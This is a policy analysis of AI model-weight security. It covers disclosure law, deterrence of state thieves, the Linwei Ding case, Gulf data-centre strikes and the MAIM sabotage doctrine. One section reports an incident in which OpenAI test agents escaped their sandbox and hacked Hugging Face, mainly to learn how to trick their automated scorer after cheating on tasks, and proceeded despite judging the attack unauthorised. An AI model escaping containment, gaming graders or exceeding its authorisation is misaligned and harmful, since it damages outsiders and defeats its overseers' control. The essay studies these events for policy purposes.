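Disclosure rules push the other way, though none fits weight theft well. A rule the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 requires companies listed on American exchanges to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The attorney general can delay the disclosure on grounds of national security or public safety. The company is the first to judge whether an incident is material, and it may find reasons to doubt that copying a file matters to investors when sales have not changed. The rule also does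 not cover most privately held companies.

California's SB 53 requires developers of advanced AI to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company could lawfully say nothing while a foreign intelligence service quietly used its model. The European Union's Code of Practice is stricter. Developers that sign it agree to report a serious security breach involving a model, including theft of its weights, within five days. But they report to the EU's AI Office, and an American threat of punishment depends on the US government learning of the theft.

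A company also can't report what it doesn't know. A duty to report may even discourage companies from looking hard, because weak monitoring leaves them with fewer incidents to disclose. Regulators can reduce this temptation by also requiring a minimum level of monitoring, or by protecting companies that report promptly from some lawsuits. However, protection from lawsuits also weakens a company's incentive to secure the weights.

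### Identifying the thief and hurting it

Gekker and colleagues, whose agenda for AI security includes a proposal to deter foreign thieves, think the US government usually identifies who is behind a major cyber operation. Proving it in public is harder, so the accused state can deny responsibility. They conclude that the government needs to decide in advance how it will respond to a denial. Otherwise the denial may delay the response until officials have moved on to other matters.

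Finding a painful penalty may be harder, since sanctions do little to an intelligence service. Washington could instead punish companies that receive the weights, which works best if the state that stole them wanted to help its AI industry. If that state wanted them for military planning or hacking, Washington would have to penalize its wider economy and accept the retaliation that would probably follow.

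Some researchers think that fear of being caught already restrains states. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on sabotaged models, argues that a state caught attacking American companies damages its diplomatic relations and risks retaliation. Yet it also considers states the most likely to carry out the sabotage it describes, because they have the motive, the resources and a record of similar operations. Spying probably does less diplomatic damage than sabotage, so fear of being caught should restrain a state less when it only wants to copy the weights.

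An intelligence service considering weight theft will also look at how the United States responded to earlier hacks. Washington put wider sanctions over Salt Typhoon's hacking of telephone networks on hold for a trade truce, so the service could reasonably expect similar treatment unless American officials persuaded it that they cared much more about AI models than about those networks.

### The Linwei Ding case

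The best-known American prosecution for stealing AI secrets concerned an insider, not a foreign intelligence service. Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023 he copied confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* describes the material as covering Google's specialised AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips into a supercomputer. These were secrets about how to train and run large models, and the charges did not concern any model's weights.

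While still working for Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. A Zhisuan document contained the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform. Prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's identity card to make it look as if Ding was in the office while he was in China, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

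In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the thefts as committed for China's benefit. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of all seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) gives the maximum prison term as 15 years for each espionage count and 10 years for each theft count.

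To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government. They do not have to prove that the government recruited him, as the Second Circuit confirmed in *U.S. v. Zheng* (2024). Chhabria found that Ding's prosecutors had not proved even intent or knowledge for the period from May 2022 to April 2023. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only later in 2023.

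Ding downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, after that application. But the judge told prosecutors that they had not presented the download to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. The espionage counts may therefore have failed partly because of how prosecutors built their case. Ding's clumsiness also helped him. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, by the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), notes that such ineptitude can weaken the proof that a thief meant to help a government.

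On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. He also ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The sentence exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought did not reflect how serious the theft was. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, so the outcome could still change.

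The government then punished companies that the criminal case had not reached. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. The department said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan early funding in return for a stake (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan and says it had no warning of the sanctions. It has more to lose than a spy agency, since it has backed some of China's most promising start-ups, at least two of which are considering stock-market listings in Hong Kong (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

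Under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, once the president has named a foreign entity in a report, he must impose at least five of the penalties the Act lists, which include freezing assets and adding the entity to the Entity List (text on GovInfo, a US government site). Mandatory penalties should make a threat more believable, but the government still has to decide to name someone. It first did so in February 2026, more than three years after the law passed, when the State Department sanctioned a Russian broker of stolen trade secrets and two of his companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

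Ding's case suggests that the threat of punishment is more credible against insiders than against foreign services. Ding lived and worked in the United States, used accounts that investigators could trace to him, and had an employer that cooperated with the police. An officer in Beijing who recruits an engineer faces almost no risk of punishment, and can look for another engineer if the first goes to prison.

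Punishing insiders can still make theft harder for a foreign service, because engineers who fear prison will ask for more money or refuse. A sentence of under a year may not deter someone who expects to become rich from a start-up, although he would also risk his career. A longer sentence might help, but Google would have gained more from catching Ding earlier, since he copied files for almost a year and remained an employee for another seven months.

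Prosecutors have also had difficulty with defendants closer to a foreign state. In the first American case to charge a Chinese state-owned enterprise with economic espionage, they accused the Pangang Group of stealing DuPont's method for making a white pigment. The Justice Department dropped the case mid-trial and cannot bring the charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

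### A national AI deterrence strategy

Gekker and colleagues propose that the United States decide before a major attack how it would respond to the theft or sabotage of AI systems. A detailed, largely classified internal plan would guide the departments that have to act. The government would also issue a shorter, deliberately less specific public declaration warning other states that attacks on American AI systems will have consequences. Possible responses include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures.

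In October 2024, a national security memorandum made it official policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence threats. But private companies own the most advanced systems, and the US government has made no clear commitment to respond if somebody steals them. No single office is responsible for extending existing deterrence policy to AI.

The proposed work begins outside government, where researchers could work out which responses would be proportionate to stealing weights, sabotaging a data centre or coercing an employee. Others could list existing legal powers and study how particular adversaries would interpret an American declaration. Senior officials would then have to agree on a plan across the State Department, the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the military and the intelligence agencies. The plan should also settle what AI companies owe the government and what help they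 can expect from it.

The classified part could make punishment more likely by settling arguments between departments in advance. With such a plan, officials might have had a response to Salt Typhoon ready that did not threaten the trade truce. But a plan cannot deter a foreign intelligence service that does not know about it. The service would have to judge American intentions from the public declaration, private warnings and what Washington did after earlier thefts.

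The proposed deterrence strategy ranked first in importance in an exercise with experts in AI, cybersecurity and national security. The researchers interviewed five people and listed about 60 project ideas. They then held a workshop where 14 participants (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added ideas and rated each one from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so a top rating counted ten times as much as the next one down. The deterrence strategy scored 46.89, just ahead of sharing threat intelligence with AI companies, which scored 46.75. One heading in the paper lists the strategy as tenth in importance, but every ranking table lists it first, so the heading is probably a mistake.

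The narrow lead means very little. The experts could leave projects unrated, and the published average is possible only if nine of them rated this strategy. Four must have given it a 5, the top rating, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2. If one of the four had chosen 4 instead of 5, the score would have dropped to 36.89 and the strategy would have come seventh. The experts also disagreed about it more than about the average project.

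Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. After adjusting for effort and for work already under way, the researchers gave the strategy a cost-effectiveness score of 0.18, compared with 2.29 for a shared library of security advice. The exercise shows that several well-informed people consider a deterrence strategy very important, but it did not test whether the strategy would deter anyone.

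### The case against declared red lines

A red line is an act that a government publicly promises to punish. Declaring weight theft a red line would remove some doubt about American intentions but also make failure to act more damaging. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. After a sarin attack near Damascus a year later, he prepared air strikes and then accepted a deal under which Syria agreed to surrender its chemical weapons. Defenders of the decision point to the weapons Syria gave up, while critics think other governments learned from it that an American red line was negotiable.

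Weight theft could put a president in a worse position, because he might know who was responsible but be unable to reveal how he knew. If he did nothing, the public might never find out that anyone had defied his warning, but the thief would have good reason to ignore the next one.

A precise threat also shows attackers what they can do without being punished. If the US government promised to punish only the theft of complete weights, a foreign intelligence service might take training methods or unpublished results instead. But a threat to punish every intrusion at an AI company would not be credible, because states probe important networks all the time.

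Gekker and colleagues themselves warn against rigid public commitments, which could force a government to escalate or leave it without a suitable response to an unexpected case. They also warn that naming AI systems as strategic assets could advertise their value and vulnerability. This second risk is probably small for the best-known companies, since foreign intelligence services already know that leading models are valuable. It matters more for a little-known supplier whose importance an American declaration might reveal.

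A vague threat may lead a cautious adversary to assume the worst, but an adversary that has watched Washington postpone sanctions may assume that nothing will happen. The government could reduce this risk by stating clearly which act it will punish while keeping the penalty flexible. It could say publicly that it will treat the theft of weights as more serious than ordinary spying, and warn particular governments privately about what they stand to lose.

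The government could also choose a modest penalty that it was willing to impose every time. In the worked example, always acting would raise the chance of punishment from 10 to 20 per cent. If the company had also halved the chance of a successful theft, a penalty of just over 400 would deter the state. But government resolve alone could not raise the chance of punishment above 20 per cent, because the company would still miss half the thefts and report only half of those it noticed.

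## Attackers and targets that neither half covers

A threat of punishment works only on an attacker with something to lose, and only if some government will act for the victim. In July 2026, software belonging to OpenAI broke into another company, and there was no foreign spy or competitor to threaten.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks by itself, had broken into its systems. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that the company had gone to law enforcement before anyone knew where the agent came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

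OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the models had reduced safeguards and ran on virtual computers that should have had no internet access. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, but the models rarely gave up. They found a way onto the internet and began looking for answers on other companies' systems.

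*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the research groups METR and Redwood Research found when they examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work. About 1,200 agents running in separate test environments were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI says the effort was useless because most agents had already got the right answers by cheating and the scorer did not run the check they were trying to evade.

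Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. For about a week, Hugging Face could not rule out a foreign attacker. A government that retaliated during that week might have punished the wrong country. OpenAI settled the question by coming forward, but other victims cannot count on their attackers to do the same.

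Hugging Face could have fixed the flaws that let the agents in, but OpenAI was in the best position to stop the attack because it controlled the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was.

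Threatening the agents themselves would probably have achieved little. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, but the group went ahead. Some agents also recruited others to deliberately end their own runs, because the group might learn something about the scorer from the result. Threatening to switch off such an agent would do little to deter it. Its developer can instead work on prevention, by training the agent to behave differently or confining it better.

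### Making the developer pay

OpenAI, the developer, does have money, offices and executives within reach of American courts, so a threat of liability against it is easier to believe than a threat against a foreign intelligence service. Liability is meant to make the developer more careful when it decides how to test its models.

Suppose safer tests would cost $30 million and cut the chance of an accident from 30 to 10 per cent, and an accident would do $200 million of harm to outsiders. The tests would save outsiders $40 million on average. A developer that expected to pay for only half the harm would save $20 million, so it would not buy the tests. It would buy them if it had to pay for all the harm.

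Criminal law fits this attack poorly because Congress wrote the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for people who break in on purpose, and no human directed the attack. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) cite a provision against intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage. They argue that prosecutors could call it reckless to run a hacking test with safeguards disabled and a possible route to the internet. But recklessness is enough only for the damage. Prosecutors would still have to prove that OpenAI intended the access, which is the hard part.

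Schneier asks how the OpenAI case differs from that of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers in 1988. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction even though the program spread without further instructions from him. One difference is that Morris deliberately released his program onto a network of other people's computers, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained. Cohen and colleagues wrote in August that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion. British law may have a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya asks in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* whether releasing such a system negligently or recklessly should be an offence.

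Civil cases look more promising. A California law, AB 316, bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own. A non-profit relied on this law when it sued OpenAI on 29 September, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). It wants a court order against further unauthorised access and does not seek damages. Hugging Face, which suffered the intrusion, is not a party to the suit. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

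California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that he alleges the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* adds that the company had disclosed 27 such incidents, and that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. No court has yet tested the claims.

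Bonta calls the attack entirely foreseeable. OpenAI researchers had helped write a paper in May about ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking. The paper documented that agents tended to look for weaknesses other than the ones they had to exploit. Seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, notes that an earlier OpenAI model solved 210 tasks in the paper's trials, but 90 of those did not count because the model had not used the assigned weakness. That is evidence that OpenAI should have expected agents to stray from their assigned targets, though attacking an outside company is a much bigger step.

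The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that investigators recovered from the attack, the total would be $88 million. The court's other orders may matter more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Liability would then work partly by making OpenAI improve its defences.

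The main weakness of liability is that the developer holds most of the evidence. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, and might never have known if Anthropic had not looked. California's suit draws on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, so the next developer's lawyers may advise it to investigate or publish less. Making developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless would remove one reason for that advice, because evidence that a company knew of a risk would no longer increase what it owed. But the company could still save money if nobody discovered the harm.

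Mandatory reporting could help, but current laws may not cover a case like this one. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI could argue that the attack met neither test. They recommend that companies report unexpected or dangerous behaviour before it does serious harm, with an option to combine and anonymise reports so that companies do not suffer for looking for such behaviour.

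It is too early to tell how much the legal pressure has changed OpenAI's behaviour. OpenAI locked away the main model responsible, delayed some training and announced stronger isolation and monitoring on 26 August. By then 15 state attorneys general had ordered it to preserve evidence (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)), but neither lawsuit had begun. Bad publicity or alarm inside the company could also explain the changes.

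The changes were not enough to prevent another escape. California's complaint alleges that an agent got out of its test environment on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours until staff stepped in. Liability can make a developer try harder, but it cannot make up for containment methods that do not work yet. A regulator would need the power to stop a test in those cases, not only to penalise the developer afterwards.

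### Data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone struck near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* describes this as the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran later confirmed it had targeted Amazon.

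The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from firefighting caused more damage. Two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline. Each zone is a separate group of data centres, so customers can move their work to another zone if one fails. This protects them well against a fire or a local power cut, but less well against an enemy that can hit two zones on the same day. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports roughly 60 disrupted services. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports outages in banking and payments.

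Amazon could keep spare copies of data in other countries and repair its buildings quickly, but it depended on the Emirati and Bahraini armed forces and their allies to shoot down drones. Its public response was to work with local authorities and put staff safety first (Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*).

A threat to punish Iran for hitting data centres would probably have had little effect. The United States was already bombing Iran and had helped kill its leader, so Iran's government could not expect peace in return for sparing Amazon's data centres. Washington could still have threatened a worse attack, but it would have had to persuade Iran that this attack would not come if it left the data centres alone.

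Iran could also claim a military reason for the strikes. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US armed forces run an unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, though they did not disclose whether the attacks affected them. Under the laws of war, a commercial building can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action. When an AI company sells to the armed forces, its government has more reason to protect it and the enemy has more reason to attack it. Iran later threatened other data centres in the region.

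The reported outages affected ordinary businesses, and none of these accounts mentions damage to the training of a leading model. But a training site in the Gulf would have the same weakness, because a company can install its own locks and firewalls there but has to rely on local air defences.

### Developers in Europe

European developers have stronger protectors than a data centre in Bahrain does, but would find it harder than American developers to get a thief punished. Suppose a foreign competitor stole model weights from Mistral. The French government could prosecute the thieves, expel diplomats or use its own military hackers. Economic sanctions would probably hurt a commercial thief more, but the European Union decides on most of these. All 27 member governments have to agree, so the one with the most trade at stake can block them. The Union first used its sanctions against hackers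 in July 2020, for attacks that included WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive malware outbreaks from 2017.

American penalties reach further because many companies need dollars and American chips. But if Washington used them to protect a foreign company, it would risk retaliation to help a competitor of American companies. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which makes penalties mandatory, covers only trade secrets that belong to Americans.

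A developer in a smaller country has even less to threaten attackers with, so it depends more on denial. It can rent computers from an American cloud company with better security than it could afford to build, but it must then trust that company and the US government. If the American developers also become harder to steal from, thieves may turn to less protected developers elsewhere that have something almost as good. Sharing security methods and threat warnings with allies would reduce this problem at much lower risk than promising to retaliate on their behalf.

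### Retaliation against companies

Amazon had not attacked Iran, but it suffered for a decision that the American and Israeli governments made. This reverses the usual worry that a government will not risk retaliation for a company's sake.

The problem is older than commercial AI. From late 2011 to mid-2013, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic. Many American officials saw this as revenge for sanctions and for the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. The banks spent tens of millions of dollars on keeping their websites online. Prosecutors charged seven Iranians in 2016, but the charges did not reimburse the banks.

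Companies that carry out operations under the August 2026 memorandum would be more obvious targets. Mondaq (2026) warns that adversaries may see them as combatants instead of victims. Its example is an American operation against Flax Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. Hackers in China flooded their opponent with traffic in response, and stopped only when they learned it was the FBI. If they stopped out of fear of the FBI, a private security firm could not expect the same restraint. But they may have stopped because they thought they had already lost, so this single case is only suggestive.

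The government could give these firms some protection by announcing that it would treat an attack on a participant as an attack on itself. That would make retaliation riskier, but it would also confirm that the firm had acted for the United States, which a foreign government could use to justify a response against American officials or troops. Extending the promise to every company that supplied evidence would be harder still. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint, quoted in Fair Observer, expects security chiefs to want assurances that the information they share will not expose their own systems.

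A participating firm could face lawsuits as well as revenge, since the memorandum does not appear to protect it from civil claims. If the firm disabled an innocent person's computer that an attacker had been using, the owner could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for ordinary negligence or, in some cases, over intellectual property.

Insurance may not cover retaliation by a state. Policies commonly exclude war, and insurers have argued that this exclusion applies to hacking by foreign governments. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for damage from the NotPetya cyberattack, which the United States blames on Russian military intelligence. Its insurers cited the war exclusion and refused to pay. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, but by then the insurance market Lloyd's of London had told its members to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks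 from their specialist cyber policies.

Congress could share these losses, as it did for terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, when it promised to cover part of insurers' payouts for a very large attack. The government would then bear more of the cost of its own decisions and have more reason to warn companies before acting. In return, it could require companies to maintain a minimum level of security.

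### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states should remain able to sabotage each other's AI projects, because this could stop any one state from racing for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

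Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start their argument with superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. A state that built it first might dominate all the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals that feared either result would try to disable the project before it succeeded. They could start by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training, attack the power supply or cooling of its data centres, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. If every state expected this, none would have much to gain from a race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are already vulnerable enough that this describes the present.

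MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, since the threat is that the project will fail. But it reverses the usual roles, because the foreign saboteur does the deterring and the AI company is on the side its rivals want to restrain.

This is why strong private defences could weaken the deterrent. Suppose a state values dominance at 100, and a project to achieve it costs 20 and has a 50 per cent chance of success without interference. The state expects to gain 50 − 20 = 30. If rivals can stop 80 per cent of the projects that would otherwise succeed, the chance of success falls to 10 per cent and the state expects to lose 10, so it does better not to start. If the company hardens its systems until sabotage works only 20 per cent of the time, the chance of success rises to 40 per cent and the state expects to gain 20.

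Government punishment could also weaken MAIM. If Washington could credibly threaten a severe response to any sabotage, rivals might not dare to attempt it, and under this theory American AI companies would then be freer to race. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar reasoning in 1972, when they agreed to limit their ballistic missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

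The conflict with weight security is only partial. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for tight protection of model weights, to keep them from terrorists and other dangerous groups. A company can make theft harder by encrypting its weights and limiting outgoing data, while leaving the power lines to its data centre open to sabotage. But isolated networks and vetted staff would keep out people who want to corrupt a training run as well as those who want to copy the result. A rival that could no longer interfere quietly would have to choose between doing nothing and doing something much more violent.

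Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that rivals would find it very hard to observe each other's progress reliably. They can count data centres and chips, but a breakthrough may come from a better method that needs fewer of either. A leading project is hard to hide completely, because it needs enormous amounts of electricity and many employees whom spies can recruit. Even so, rivals can detect a project much more easily than they can tell how close it is to superintelligence.

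False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose 10 out of 200 large training runs are real attempts at dominance, and a state's spies recognise 90 per cent of those but also mistake 10 per cent of the ordinary commercial runs for them. They would flag 9 real attempts and 19 ordinary runs. If the state sabotaged all 28, about two-thirds of its targets would be projects that were not seeking dominance.

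Private ownership makes it more likely that a rival state will mistake a training run for national policy and attack. A company decides for commercial reasons when to train a larger model, and its own government may know little about the decision. The company also has no recognised way to reassure a foreign ministry beforehand. Outside inspections could help, but companies would have to show inspectors some of the secrets they are trying to protect.

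The other main objection is the risk of escalation. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation after a nuclear attack, which nobody could overlook. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack first, on uncertain evidence, to prevent something that has not happened yet. The victim may not see the attack as limited, especially if it has nuclear weapons and thinks the sabotage is the start of a war.

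The strikes on Amazon are weak evidence for either side of this argument. They confirm that a state can put commercial data centres out of action and that the harm spreads quickly to banks and other customers. But they took place during a war, so they do not show whether such an attack in peacetime would start one.

An American AI company has little reason to weaken its own defences for the sake of MAIM. If it left its data centres open to sabotage, it would be vulnerable to criminals and to any state that wanted to get ahead, and it could not tell their attacks from one meant to keep the peace. If governments wanted data centres to stay vulnerable, they would have to agree on it and find a way to check each other's compliance.
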